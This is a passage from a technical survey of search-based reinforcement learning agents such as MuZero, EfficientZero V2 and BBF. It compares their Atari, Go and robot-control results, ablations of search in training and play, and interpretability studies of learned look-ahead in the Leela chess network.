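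Ye and colleagues did not run this experiment, and none of their ablations turns off the search. The later EfficientZero V2 ablations vary the search method and the value target, so they don't settle the question either.

### EfficientZero V2

EfficientZero creates an edge for every action, so it can't control a motor that accepts any setting within a range. On simulated robots, Ye and colleagues had to restrict each motor to five settings and tested only three simple tasks. *EfficientZero V2* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) removed this limit by combining the random candidates of Gumbel MuZero with the sampled actions of Sampled MuZero.

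For continuous actions, the policy network outputs the mean and spread of a bell curve. At the root, the program draws 16 candidate actions, some from this curve and the rest from a flattened version of it. If the flattened curve is twice as wide, 13% of its draws fall more than three of the policy's standard deviations from the mean, compared with 0.3% of draws from the original. The search can therefore test actions the policy would almost never propose, which Sampled MuZero could not do when it sampled only from its policy. Deeper in the tree, the program draws fewer actions, all from the policy, so it can look further ahead with the same number of simulations.

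Sequential Halving then picks the candidate with the highest estimated value. The best of a set is at least as good as the set's average, so on average the chosen action is at least as good as one drawn from the policy. As with Gumbel MuZero, this holds only if the estimated values are correct. For tasks with many dimensions of movement, the policy network learns to make the chosen action more likely instead of copying a whole distribution.

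EfficientZero V2 also relies more on its model to compute value targets. For old data, it uses no recorded rewards and takes the search value at the position itself as the target:

$$z_t = \nu_t$$

This removes the influence of outdated play, but it also removes real rewards from the value target, so an error in the model can pass directly into the value network. Wang and colleagues therefore use the usual multi-step target during the first 40,000 training steps and for the newest data.

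They derive an upper limit on the search value's error that shrinks with more simulations. Like Guei and colleagues' argument about averaging, the limit can hold only if the errors of different simulations tend to cancel.

On Atari 100k, EfficientZero V2 reached a mean of 242.8% and a median of 128.6% with 16 simulations per search, compared with EfficientZero's 50. It beat EfficientZero in 21 of the 26 games, though its score in *Freeway* fell from 21.8 to 0. Wang and colleagues also tested it on 40 robot-control settings, each with a maximum score of 1,000. With camera images as input, it averaged 726.1 over 20 tasks, compared with 498.5 for DreamerV3, an agent that trains its policy on imagined experience and acts without a search. With joint positions and speeds as input, it averaged 723.2, slightly less than the 740.9 of TD-MPC2, another agent that plans when it acts. But TD-MPC2 predicts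 9,216 latent states for each decision, compared with EfficientZero V2's 32. EfficientZero V2's advantage over other agents narrows when all of them get more experience.

### BBF, an agent without search

Schwarzer, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2023), in *Bigger, Better, Faster*, reached similar Atari scores without search. Their agent, BBF, uses a form of Q-learning and takes the action its network gives the highest value.

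BBF relies mainly on a larger network, with 15 layers that are four times as wide as in the standard design. The performance of SR-SPR, the agent BBF builds on, collapsed as its network grew, so Schwarzer and colleagues added measures against overfitting. BBF updates its network eight times for every action, but every 40,000 updates it resets the later layers and moves the earlier ones halfway toward random weights. After each reset, it learns from the rewards of the next 10 steps, then gradually reduces that number to 3 while raising γ from 0.97 to 0.997.

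| | EfficientZero | EfficientZero V2 | BBF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean score | 194.3% | 242.8% | 224.7% |
| Median score | 109.0% | 128.6% | 91.7% |
| Simulations before each action | 50 | 16 | None |
| Training examples per action in the game | About 307 | 256 | About 256 |

BBF has a higher mean than EfficientZero but a lower median, and EfficientZero V2 has a higher mean and median than either. EfficientZero V2 beats BBF in 16 games and loses to it in 10.

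BBF takes much less compute to train than EfficientZero. Schwarzer and colleagues estimate that EfficientZero trains for about 8.5 hours on 4 GPUs and 512 processor cores, while BBF trains for 10 hours on half a GPU and a single processor. That is 34 GPU-hours for EfficientZero and 5 for BBF, although the GPUs may differ. BBF has a larger network, with about 39 million parameters. Wang and colleagues point out that EfficientZero V2 has fewer parameters than BBF and makes fewer updates per action. However, each of its updates uses eight times as many examples, so both agents process about the same number of examples per action.

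Wang and colleagues credit their agent's lead over BBF to the learned model and the Gumbel search. The two agents differ in so many other ways that the scores can't confirm this. BBF reached a human level on this benchmark without searching, much as Muesli did with 200 million frames.

BBF also provides indirect evidence about the consistency loss. It trains its network to predict its own future latent states, with a loss that Schwarzer and colleagues call extremely similar to EfficientZero's. Removing this loss reduced BBF's score substantially. BBF never uses these predictions for search, so the benefit must come from the representation. Part of the benefit in EfficientZero probably comes from the representation too, but we can't tell how much from this result. Murphy ranks the loss only sixth among BBF's ingredients, behind network size, the number of updates, resets, the changing reward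 horizon and a penalty on large weights.

### Atari 100k in 2025 and 2026

In July 2025, *Accurate and Efficient World Modeling with Masked Latent Transformers* still named EfficientZero V2 as the state of the art, and noted that it runs a tree search at every step. The paper's own agent, EMERALD, learns a detailed model of each game but does not search when it acts. TWISTER, from *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025), and the agent in *DyMoDreamer* (2025), which builds on DreamerV3, also act without search. TWISTER set a record among model-based agents that don't use look-ahead search. All three agents use their models for background planning.

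Work on Q-learning agents that don't use search continued in 2026. *Sample-Efficient Ensemble Reinforcement Learning at Scale* (Feigenbaum, Krylov and Fox, 2026) combines five BBF networks into one agent, MeanQ-BBF, which averages their value estimates. It reports an interquartile mean of 0.96 for MeanQ-BBF and 0.84 for a single BBF, where 1 is the human level. This measure averages the middle half of all runs, which limits the influence of games like *Breakout*. Both agents made only two updates per action to save computation, whereas the original BBF made eight and scored above 1. MeanQ-BBF has about 195 million parameters and takes eight times as much computing time as BBF. A single BBF network widened to a similar size scored 0.72, worse than the standard-width network.

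| Agent | Year | Mean | Median | Searches when it acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientZero V2 | 2024 | 242.8% | 128.6% | Yes |
| TWISTER | 2025 | 162% | 77% | No |
| EMERALD | 2025 | 134% | 51% | No |
| DyMoDreamer | 2025 | 156.6% | 71.3% | No |
| MeanQ-BBF | 2026 | About 200% | About 76% | No |

The mean and median for MeanQ-BBF are calculated from the game scores that Feigenbaum and colleagues list. *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) also describes its Q-learning agent's results on the benchmark as competitive. But newer agents don't always score higher. The Q-learning agent in *NASDAQ* (2026) scored 17 in *Breakout*, compared with 371 for the older BBF.

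The benchmark favours some abilities over others. Its 26 games don't require advanced exploration or memory, and they respond predictably to every action. Schwarzer and colleagues also tested BBF with "sticky" actions, where the game repeats the previous action a quarter of the time, and found little change in performance. The 29 Atari games outside the benchmark were significantly harder for BBF. Even within the benchmark, no agent had reached human level in every game from two hours of play.

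## How much performance depends on search

After training, MuZero can play with a long search, a short search or no search, and the difference in score measures how much the search adds. With a single simulation, the agent takes the action that its policy network rates highest.

### Longer searches in Go and Atari

In 2019, Schrittwieser and colleagues varied how long trained Go agents could search before each move. The agents had trained with 800 simulations per move, which take about 0.1 seconds, and were tested with up to 10 seconds, or roughly 80,000 simulations. MuZero became stronger over this whole range and kept pace with AlphaZero, which searched with the real rules. This is surprising because MuZero's model had trained to predict only five moves ahead.

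Atari agents gained much less from longer searches. They had trained with 50 simulations per search, and their mean score across the 57 games rose slightly up to about 100 simulations, levelled off, then fell a little with much longer searches. The policy network already played well without search. Schrittwieser and colleagues suspect that the model is less accurate in Atari than in Go, but most Atari games may also offer less to gain from looking ahead.

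They also tracked the gap between play with and without search during training. The gap persisted throughout in both *Ms. Pac-Man* and Go, and was much larger in Go. It did not close because a better policy network also guides a better search, which finds moves that the network has yet to learn.

### Removing search from training and from play

These tests leave out what search contributes earlier, while the networks are learning. To measure this, Hamrick and colleagues trained five versions of MuZero on eight tasks in 2020:

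- the Atari games *Ms. Pac-Man* and *Hero*
- Minipacman, a small maze game modelled on *Ms. Pac-Man*
- Sokoban
- 9×9 Go against the program Pachi
- Acrobot, a double pendulum that the agent has to swing up and balance
- Cheetah, a simulated animal that has to run
- Humanoid, a simulated body that has to stand up.

The versions differ in whether they use deep search to compute the policy targets, to choose actions during training, and to choose actions in the tests. Agents that don't search in the tests draw their actions from the policy network. Scores in the table are scaled so that an untrained network gets 0% and the complete agent gets 100%.

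| Version | Policy targets | Actions in training | Actions in tests | Median score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step | One-step look-ahead | Policy network | Policy network | 46.7% |
| Search for learning | Deep search | Policy network | Policy network | 68.5% |
| Search for data | One-step look-ahead | Deep search | Policy network | 66.7% |
| Search for both | Deep search | Deep search | Policy network | 90.3% |
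| Complete MuZero | Deep search | Deep search | Deep search | 100% |

Using search during training, both to compute policy targets and to choose actions, raises the median score by 43.6 points, while searching at test time adds only 9.7 points.

The one-step version is an imperfect baseline because its model was trained to predict only one step ahead, while the models in the other four versions were trained to predict five. Training on one step instead of five was enough to lower Muesli's performance, so part of the gap between 46.7% and the other scores may come from the poorer model.

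The median also hides large differences between tasks:

| Task | Search for learning | Search for data | Search for both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acrobot | −0.1% | 27.7% | 32.6% |
| 9×9 Go | 48.8% | 34.5% | 55.5% |
| Humanoid | 77.3% | 86.2% | 87.7% |
| Sokoban | 69.4% | 0.0% | 88.1% |
| *Ms. Pac-Man* | 46.0% | 57.7% | 92.5% |
| Cheetah | 88.8% | 75.7% | 94.8% |
| Minipacman | 67.6% | 104.9% | 96.8% |
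| *Hero* | 91.9% | 109.4% | 100.3% |

Searching during play matters most in Acrobot and 9×9 Go. Without it, the agent's Acrobot score falls from 620 to 203, and its win rate against Pachi in Go falls from 72% to 40%. In *Hero*, the agent does just as well without search.

Sokoban lies in between. The complete agent solves 97% of levels, and the policy network alone solves 85%. The difference of about 12 points understates the effect of search, because the agent fails five times as often without it.

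### Depth and number of simulations in training

Hamrick and colleagues also varied how deep the search could go during training, then tested the policy network alone. Depth made little difference in most tasks. Even in Sokoban and Go, the network learned to play reasonably well when trained with a search only two steps deep. Deeper search tended to give better results in Go, Sokoban, Acrobot and *Ms. Pac-Man*, most consistently in Go, but gave worse results in Minipacman.

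In another experiment, the program used the pUCT formula only down to a certain depth and drew actions from the policy network below that depth. Using pUCT only at the root worked about as well as using it throughout the tree, with the possible exception of Go. For most of these tasks, comparing a few first moves and following the policy network from there provides a good enough training signal. This is still planning with a model, but it is much simpler than a full tree search.

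The number of simulations mattered more. In every task, training with more simulations per search produced stronger policy networks, though in many tasks performance fell when the number became too high. In *Ms. Pac-Man*, agents sometimes learned well with only two simulations per search, which fits DeepMind's earlier success with six.

Larger searches also use computation that could go into more training. *Revisiting Regularized Policy Optimization for Stable and Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measured this trade-off for AlphaZero in 9×9 Go. The experiment fixed the total number of simulated moves at between 200 million and 800 million and varied the number per search from 2 to 64. Under the same limit, an agent that uses 64 simulations per move can make only an eighth as many updates to its networks as one that uses 8. Agents learned most efficiently with about 8 simulations per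 move. This is consistent with the 2020 experiments, in which larger searches helped, because those agents received as many updates as the others and used more computation.

### When more search makes play worse

Hamrick and colleagues then varied only the search that the trained agents used during play, in every task except Go. The complete agents scored a median of 7.4 percentage points higher than the same agents without search. This is a little less than the 9.7 points in the earlier comparison, which included Go and used a separately trained agent for each condition.

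Using 625 simulations per search instead of the usual 10 to 50 lowered the score by a median of 4.7 points. With more simulations, scores rose in Acrobot and Sokoban, fell in Minipacman, and showed no clear trend in the other four tasks. One possible cause of the lower scores is that errors in the learned model build up over long imagined sequences.

To check this, they replaced the learned model with the real simulator and kept the policy and value networks. More simulations now helped in every task except *Hero*, but the median gain over the normal agent was only about 2 points. The score in *Ms. Pac-Man* more than doubled with 625 simulations. But the simulator contains information that the agent can't see on the screen, such as when the ghosts will stop being edible, so a realistic model might not achieve the same gain.

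Very long searches do harm because of the learned model, but even a perfect model would add little in most of these tasks. One reason is that the search also depends on the value network, which can make it fragile. Hamrick and colleagues showed this by replacing MuZero's tree search with breadth-first search, which tries every action at one depth before going deeper. It ignores the policy prior and takes the action with the highest estimated value. Performance collapsed with any amount of this search, even with the perfect simulator.

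In Sokoban, the player has five possible actions, so after five simulations the search has tried each action once and compares the five values. The agent played far worse this way than the policy network did alone. The simulator predicts the next positions correctly, so the mistake must be in the values that the network gives them. The network learned from positions that the agent reached in training, and its estimates are much less reliable for positions that follow actions the agent rarely takes.

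Suppose the agent's usual action is worth 0.9 and the other four are worth 0.5 each. The value network estimates the usual action correctly, but its estimate for each of the others is independently equally likely to be 0.5 too high or 0.5 too low. An overestimated action appears to be worth 1.0, so breadth-first search picks a bad action whenever at least one of the four is overestimated. This happens 94% of the time, and the search earns 0.525 on average. A policy network that takes the usual action 96% of the time earns 0.884.

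MuZero's own search would avoid the mistake in this example. If the other actions each have a prior of 0.01, their exploration bonuses are only about 0.06 after 25 simulations, so the search never tries them. This calculation leaves out the rescaling of values and the random noise. The policy prior therefore protects the search from errors in the value network as well as the model. He et al. found that search without the prior fails with a learned model and no value network. The breadth-first result shows that search without the prior can also fail with a perfect model and a learned value network.

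The same problem can arise even in noughts and crosses. In *Agents Explore the Environment Beyond Good Actions to Improve Their Model*, Unverzagt (2023) trained agents that combine Gumbel MuZero with EfficientZero's consistency loss. An agent that always plays well against itself gets no training data on what happens after a bad move. The trained agents made an average of 340 bad decisions across all possible positions in the game. In one example, the agent overrated a losing move after its opponent blundered.

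Unverzagt changed only how the agents gathered experience. Each training game began with more random moves and switched to normal play at a random point, so the agents learned to play from unusual positions. The average number of bad decisions fell from 340 to 0.8. Random play can cover most of noughts and crosses because the game is small, which isn't possible in Go. Unverzagt recounts that a Go opponent of amateur strength beat KataGo, a very strong program in the style of AlphaZero, by leading it into positions that never came up in its games against itself.

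### New mazes, levels and tasks

Search might be most useful in unfamiliar situations, where the policy network's learned responses are less reliable. Hamrick and colleagues tested this by training Minipacman agents on 5, 10 or 100 mazes and then running them in new ones. Some of the new mazes came from the same random generator as the training mazes, while others followed a different, hand-made design.

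With the learned model, search helped very slightly up to 125 simulations, then performance dropped sharply. With the real simulator, search helped more, especially for agents that had trained on few mazes. But their scores levelled off far below those of agents that had trained directly on the new kind of maze, and fell again at 3,125 simulations. A perfect model can't make up for policy and value networks that are inaccurate on the new mazes, because those networks guide which actions the search explores and estimate the value of the states it reaches.

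*Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models* (Anand, Walker and colleagues, 2021) reports a larger test on Procgen, a set of 16 video games with randomly generated levels. The agents trained on 500 levels of each game and then played new ones. Scores range from 0, the lowest possible result, to 1, the highest.

| Agent | Score on new levels |
|---|---|
| Q-learning, no model | 0.36 |
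| Q-learning that also learns a five-step model | 0.45 |
| MuZero | 0.50 |
| MuZero that also learns to redraw the screen | 0.57 |
| MuZero with a contrastive loss | 0.63 |
| MuZero that also predicts its future latent states | 0.64 |

The Q-learning agent shares MuZero's network design and its method of reusing old experience. Training the agent to also learn a model like MuZero's, without using the model for search, raises its score by 0.09. MuZero scores another 0.05 higher. Learning the model therefore accounts for well over half of MuZero's apparent advantage from planning.

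The remaining 0.05 doesn't measure the effect of search during play either, because Anand and colleagues count training losses computed with the model as part of "planning", and they did not test a MuZero agent that searched in training but not in play. They also say that very shallow planning, perhaps only one step, may be enough in these games.

Self-supervision, which trains the network on the observations themselves as well as on rewards, improved performance more than switching from Q-learning with a model to MuZero did. One self-supervised loss, a contrastive loss, teaches the network to tell which screens follow from its current situation. Another trains it to predict latent states and closely resembles EfficientZero's consistency loss. Decoding the latent states suggested that one benefit of self-supervision is a better model. In the game *Chaser*, ordinary MuZero's latent states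 stored the character's exact position only for the present moment, while an agent also trained to reconstruct the screen could predict the position several steps ahead.

Self-supervision helped much only when the training data was varied. With 10 training levels, it hardly improved results on new levels, but with 100 or more it improved them a lot.

New tasks were much harder than new levels. Anand and colleagues used Meta-World, in which a robot arm performs tasks such as picking up or pushing an object. In the simplest test, where only the goal position changed, Q-learning and MuZero both did almost perfectly. They then trained agents on 10 or 45 tasks and tested them on tasks with new reward functions:

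| Success rate | Q-learning | MuZero | MuZero that also redraws the screen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 training tasks | 85.2% | 97.6% | 97.8% |
| New tasks after training on 10 | 6.8% | 26.5% | 25.0% |
| 45 training tasks | 55.9% | 77.2% | 74.9% |
| New tasks after training on 45 | 10.8% | 17.7% | 18.5% |

MuZero does better than Q-learning on new tasks, but it fails at most of them. Training it to redraw the screen makes no clear difference. Learning how the arm moves isn't enough, because the reward predictions that guide the search were learned on the old tasks. After 10 million more frames of training on the new tasks, MuZero reached 94.1% when it had first trained on 10 tasks and 76.7% when it had first trained on 45. The Q-learning agent reached 80.1% and 78.1%. These experiments didn't include a Q-learning agent with a model, so we can't separate the effect of search from the effect of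 learning a model, though we partly can in Procgen.

### What a small loss without search means

The complete MuZero agent plans, because its program searches before every move, even if it would play almost as well without search. A small loss in performance when search is removed also doesn't prove that look-ahead contributed nothing to the network's good moves. The network may have learned during training to choose the moves that search would find. Alternatively, the task may not require look-ahead, or it may require it but the learned parts are too inaccurate for search to help.

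Researchers can detect absorption by varying the search used in training and testing every agent without search. In Sokoban, agents that learned from one-step targets solved no levels, even though a deep search chose their actions during training. When deep search also provided the targets, the policy network alone solved 85% of levels. Most of the skill that agents keep when they play without search therefore depends on search during training. These scores don't show whether the network itself looks ahead.

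In *When Search Teaches Style*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) measured how much an agent's networks absorb one skill from search: defending against immediate threats in 9×9 Gomoku and full-size Go. They gave AlphaZero agents a hand-written module that directed the search toward urgent tactical moves, and turned it on or off independently in training and testing. If an agent trained with the module defends better when it is off than an agent trained without it, the networks must have learned something from it.

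| Training | Module in the tests | Correct defences, Gomoku | Correct defences, Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the module | Off | 13.8% | 0.6% |
| With the module | Off | 26.3% | 33.8% |
| With the module | On | 100% | 99.6% |

The Gomoku networks learned part of the skill, but most of it disappeared when the module was removed. The near-perfect scores in the last row are expected, because the module restricts the search to forcing moves whenever it finds any. The networks' learning was also narrow. Training with the module improved defence by 17.3 percentage points on new examples of familiar threats, but by only 1.3 points on threats with unfamiliar shapes.

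Every agent still searched with the module switched off, running 32 simulations per move. In Gomoku, training with the module raised the probability that the policy network gave to tactical moves only from 2.5% to 3.4%, while their share of search visits rose from 5.0% to 10.0%. Much of the improvement may therefore have appeared in play only with search. In Go, the policy network's probability rose from 0.3% to 24.0%, which is much stronger evidence that the network itself learned the skill. The agents were also weak, so longer training might have taught them more.

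Training a network on search results doesn't guarantee that it will absorb them. *AlphaDefect* (2026) describes an agent for the card game *Slay the Spire 2* whose search improves its play. Several attempts to train the policy network on the search's choices did not preserve the gain. In one of them, 619 updates changed the network's win rate without search by −0.1 percentage points, with an uncertainty range from −3.3 to +3.1, so a small improvement is still possible.

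A task probably needs little look-ahead if agents do equally well without deep search in training and gain nothing from searching with a perfect simulator when they play. Among the eight tasks, *Hero* comes closest to this. Its agents scored at least as well with one-step targets as with deep-search targets, and searching with the simulator didn't help. Muesli's results suggest the same for Atari as a whole. But errors in the value network can also make a perfect simulator useless, as the breadth-first experiment showed. A stronger test would use the simulator to play the game to its end after each candidate action, so the comparison wouldn't depend on estimated values.

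If the learned model limits the search, improving the model should make the search more useful. Acrobot provides an example from training. The agent that used deep search only for its policy targets earned no reward, but earned some when Hamrick and colleagues also trained its model to predict observations. The pattern of results hardly changed in the other four tasks where they tried this. *Ms. Pac-Man*, where using the simulator doubled the score, may be another example, although the hidden information makes this less certain.

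Repeating a search can help show whether inaccurate value estimates or too few simulations limit performance. *AlphaDefect* reports that two independent searches of the same positions, with 32 simulations each, chose the same action 94% of the time. If 32 simulations had been too few, the choices should have varied more, so the paper suggests that inaccurate value estimates are the limit. However, a much deeper search might still find a better action that both short searches missed.

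Some newer agents also depend heavily on search during play. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks* (2026) tested an agent for the card game *Legends of Code and Magic* against ByteRL, the reigning champion program. With search, the agent won 51.35% of 10,000 games. When it instead took the action that the same policy network rated highest, it won 26.8%. The agent did not know its opponent's deck, so search helped even with incomplete information. Its strength kept rising as the number of candidate plans considered increased from 12 to 96.

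An average over whole games can also hide a few positions where search is crucial. *Finding the Time to Think* (Muppidi, Darwish and colleagues, 2026) studied AlphaZero-style agents in games that continue while the agent searches. Play improved with more simulations in Pac-Man, Tetris and the board game Hex, but longer searches also delayed the agent's response. The researchers therefore trained a small network to choose how long to search at each decision. In Pac-Man, Tetris and Snake, it could choose between 32 and 128 simulations, and the policy network alone controlled the agent during the search.

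This flexible agent beat agents that always searched for a fixed length of time, although all of them used the same amount of computation per frame in these three games. The best search length therefore depends on the situation. Part of the advantage may come from avoiding long searches when waiting is dangerous, so the result doesn't directly show where search finds better moves. To show that, researchers would have to pause the game at each position and compare the move chosen by search with the policy network's choice. Comparing overall scores with and without search can't distinguish an agent that benefits slightly from search in every position from one that rarely needs search but loses badly without it in those few positions.

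## Planning inside networks that have no search routine

To learn how a policy network arrives at a good move, researchers have examined networks that play without a search routine, mainly in chess and Sokoban. Comparing scores with and without search doesn't show this. The chess network closely resembles MuZero's policy network because both learned from the results of tree search, whereas the Sokoban network learned without a model or a search.

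### A chess network trained on search results

Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess engine in the style of AlphaZero, normally combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) studied its network without the search. This network had learned from games that an earlier version played with search. Training fits Leela's policy output to the visit counts at the root of the search tree, which are also the target for MuZero's policy network (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025, *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*). A slightly smaller Leela network has reached ratings above 2600 on the chess site Lichess without search, far better than most amateurs.

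The network is a transformer with 15 layers. It represents each of the 64 squares by a vector of 768 numbers, which every layer updates. Each layer has 24 attention heads, components that move information between squares. The network scores a move using only the final vectors of the square the piece leaves and the square it lands on. Jenner and colleagues therefore suspected that the network might also store information about a future move in the vectors of that move's squares.

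They started with 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning move and a known best continuation for both sides. The first and third moves are the player's, and the second is the opponent's reply. To exclude positions that simple rules of thumb can solve, they discarded every puzzle in which a tiny network gave more than 10% probability to any of the player's correct moves. They also required Leela's network to give each of those moves at least 50%. This left 22,500 puzzles, or 2.5%. The results therefore apply to difficult positions that Leela's network solves, not to its play in general.

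In one puzzle, White moves a knight to g6, Black has to capture it with a pawn, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. To find where Leela stores the information it uses to solve the puzzle, Jenner and colleagues ran it on the puzzle and on a slightly altered board, for example one with a pawn removed. They then ran the puzzle again, but replaced the activations of one square in one layer with those from the altered board, a technique called activation patching. If the probability of the correct move falls, the original activations carried information that Leela uses. The researchers chose alterations that changed Leela's preferred move but hardly affected the tiny network, so that patching would pick out calculations the tiny network can't do.

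They measured the effect in log odds, which for a probability p is

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}$$

Patching the third move's target square in layer 10 lowered the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. Patching the most sensitive other square in each puzzle, excluding the altered square and the first move's target, lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%. In the example, the altered square mattered most in early layers, h4 in the middle layers and g6 in the last ones. Information about the future rook move seems to influence the choice of the knight move.

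One attention head in layer 12 appears to carry some of this information. In each head, 64 × 64 = 4,096 numbers determine how much information each square takes from every other. Jenner and colleagues set one of them to zero, the one that lets the first move's target square take information from the third move's. In more than 10% of the puzzles, this lowered the log odds by more than 1.5, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 18%. Setting the head's other 4,095 numbers to zero had a much smaller effect.

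Another 78 of the network's 360 heads connect squares that a knight, bishop or rook could move between. In the puzzles with more than three moves, the researchers selected the heads for the type of piece that would land on the third move's target square and stopped them from carrying information away from that square. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of the puzzles. These heads therefore seem to compute what a piece could do from a square it hasn't reached yet.

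Jenner and colleagues also trained a probe, a small model that predicts something from a network's activations. Given the target square of the first move, t₁, it scores every square y as a possible target of the third move:

$$\text{score}(y) = h_y^{\top} U^{\top} V\, h_{t_1} + c$$

Here h is a square's vector in the network, and U, V and c are learned. A second probe of the same form predicts the square that the piece starts from. On puzzles held out of the probe's training, accuracy reached 92%. Probes trained on a copy of the network with random weights reached only 15%. This comparison matters because a probe with enough capacity could work out the move itself from the positions of the pieces.

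Most of these effects were weaker when the opponent's reply landed on a different square from the player's first move. In 83% of the puzzles the two squares were the same, often because the player sacrificed a piece and the opponent captured it. The experiments also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they don't show whether the network compares several lines.

### Longer lines and rival moves

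Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, extended these tests to the fifth and seventh moves, which are the player's third and fourth. The further away a move was, the less accurately probes could predict it. Accuracy for the seventh move was low but better than with a random network. Cruz thinks the seventh move is close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

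The effect is strongest when the opponent captures on the square the player has just moved to and the player then moves somewhere else. It is moderate when the three moves land on three different squares, and weak when the player recaptures on the square of the opponent's reply. This holds whether the three moves are the first to third, the third to fifth or the fifth to seventh. The head in layer 12 that Jenner and colleagues found also responds to the same pattern at each distance.

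A mechanism that works at several distances is more general than a store of memorised positions. However, the network's mechanism works better for some patterns of captures than for others, which would not be true of a tree search, so the network must be doing something more specialised. Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't determine whether this is "true planning or sophisticated pattern matching".

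To test whether the network considers more than one line, Cruz selected 609 puzzles in which the network gave two good first moves a probability of about one half each. Patching the third move's square in one line often made the network more likely to choose the first move of the other line. Later moves in each line therefore affect the network's choice between the two lines.

Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, examined how a newer Leela network processes competing moves. They approximated each layer's computation with a large set of simple features, only a few of which are active at once. For each of the network's two highest-rated moves, they identified the 100 features that most affected that move's probability. On average, the two sets shared about 13 features (7.05% of all the features in either set). When the network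 rated one move clearly higher, they shared about 3 (1.63%).

In those clear cases, deleting a feature changed the activations of later features in the same set by 67.1% on average, but changed those of features in the other move's set by only 1.8%. The network appears to process candidate moves in parallel, along mostly separate paths. MuZero's search instead examines one branch at a time and uses the results to choose the next branch. Part of the separation follows from the network's design, which scores each move from its own two squares. The moves may not interact much until the network converts their scores into probabilities.

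The network can also miss very short sequences of moves. In one position that Lin and colleagues analysed, White's queen could give checkmate in one move, but the network gave this move a probability of only 28.8% and preferred a pawn capture at 35.8%. Removing one of White's pawns, which had no part in the checkmate, raised the probability of the checkmating move to 91.7%. A program that tried every legal move would have found the checkmate.

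### Strong play without search

Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how well a network could play chess by imitating the results of a search. They used Stockfish 16, a leading chess engine, to evaluate 15.3 billion moves for 50 milliseconds each, in positions from 10 million human games. They trained transformers to predict these evaluations. The largest, with 270 million parameters, chooses a move by evaluating each legal move and taking the one with the highest predicted value.

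The table compares it with other programs on 10,000 puzzles and in a tournament between the programs. A lead of 400 rating points corresponds to winning about 91% of the available points.

| Program | Search | Puzzles solved | Tournament rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | None | 56.1% | 1777 |
| AlphaZero | 400 simulations | 95.6% | 2470 |
| Leela, policy network | None | 88.6% | 2292 |
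| Leela, value network | One move ahead | 95.9% | 2418 |
| Leela | 400 simulations | 99.6% | 2858 |
| Transformer trained on Stockfish | None | 95.4% | 2299 |
| Stockfish 16 | 50 ms per legal move | 99.8% | 2711 |

The transformer solved nearly as many puzzles as AlphaZero with 400 simulations. In fast games on Lichess, it reached a rating of 2895 against humans, but only 2299 against other programs. When all of its top five moves seemed certain to win, Ruoss and colleagues had Stockfish confirm this and choose among them, because the network on its own sometimes switched between ways of winning without ever finishing the game.

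Only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data, so the network can't have memorised most of the answers. But Ruoss and colleagues measured only how well it plays. As with MuZero's policy network, good play doesn't show whether the network calculates a move's consequences or relies on very good rules about the current position.

Their experiments with network depth don't settle this either. With the number of parameters held constant, networks solved 54.7% of a smaller set of puzzles with 2 layers, 40.5% with 4, 79.5% with 8, 81.3% with 16 and 79.5% with 32. Both step-by-step calculation and complex rules about the present board would need many layers. Jenner and colleagues point out that the large transformer resembles Leela's network in design and strength, and may therefore look ahead as well. Finding out would require similar tests on its activations.

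### Information that does not decide the move

A successful probe shows that some information is easy to extract from a network's activations, but not that the network uses it. In the maze with the coin and the chest, a network might store the colour of the walls, and a probe could read it perfectly, even though the colour has no effect on where the agent turns. To find out whether the colour matters, researchers would have to change the stored colour and see whether the agent then turned the other way.

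In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a large gap between what probes could read from agents and what the agents did. They studied three language models that had to navigate a small grid or buy products in a simulated online shop. In the grid, the models saw only the neighbouring cells at each step but kept a record of the cells they had already seen. The researchers trained linear probes to predict which available action was best.

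| Share of decisions | Grid | Online shop |
|---|---|---|
| Probe right, model's choice wrong | 34.2–58.3% | 39.8–43.9% |
| Probe wrong, model's choice right | 0.1–1.8% | 8.3–12.7% |

The ranges cover the three models. The researchers trained the probes, but not the models, on the correct values, so part of the gap may come from what the probes learned.

Luo and colleagues then tried to improve the models' choices by adding the direction the probe had learned to the models' activations, but this had limited and inconsistent effects. They derived another direction from how activations change when the values of the actions differ, and it worked more reliably, especially in later layers. A failed intervention therefore doesn't prove that a network ignores the information, because the direction that is easiest for a probe to read may not be the one that affects the network's later layers.

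Sandmann and colleagues found a different kind of failure in Leela's network, in which look-ahead finds the right move but the final layers replace it with another. They calculated what the network's policy would be if it stopped after each layer. They call a puzzle forgotten if the correct move was the top choice in a middle layer but not in the final output. Using selection criteria like those of Jenner and colleagues, they found 8,648 forgotten puzzles, compared with 23,601 that the network solved.

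They then repeated the look-ahead tests on the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's target square again had an unusually large effect. Probes predicted the third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% for solved puzzles. Setting the single number in layer 12 to zero still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of cases. The look-ahead mechanism appeared to work normally, but the network chose another move.

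In 87.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the correct line involved a sacrifice. The network usually preferred a quiet move, and Sandmann and colleagues suspected that its last layers favoured safe play. To test this, they changed the activations in layer 13 so that the network gave less weight to the opponent's threats. It then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the changed network solved 519 puzzles it had previously missed, but lost 129 earlier solutions. The last layers are still essential to the network's strength. Its tournament rating was 1082 when moves were taken from layer 10, compared with 2268 for the full network.

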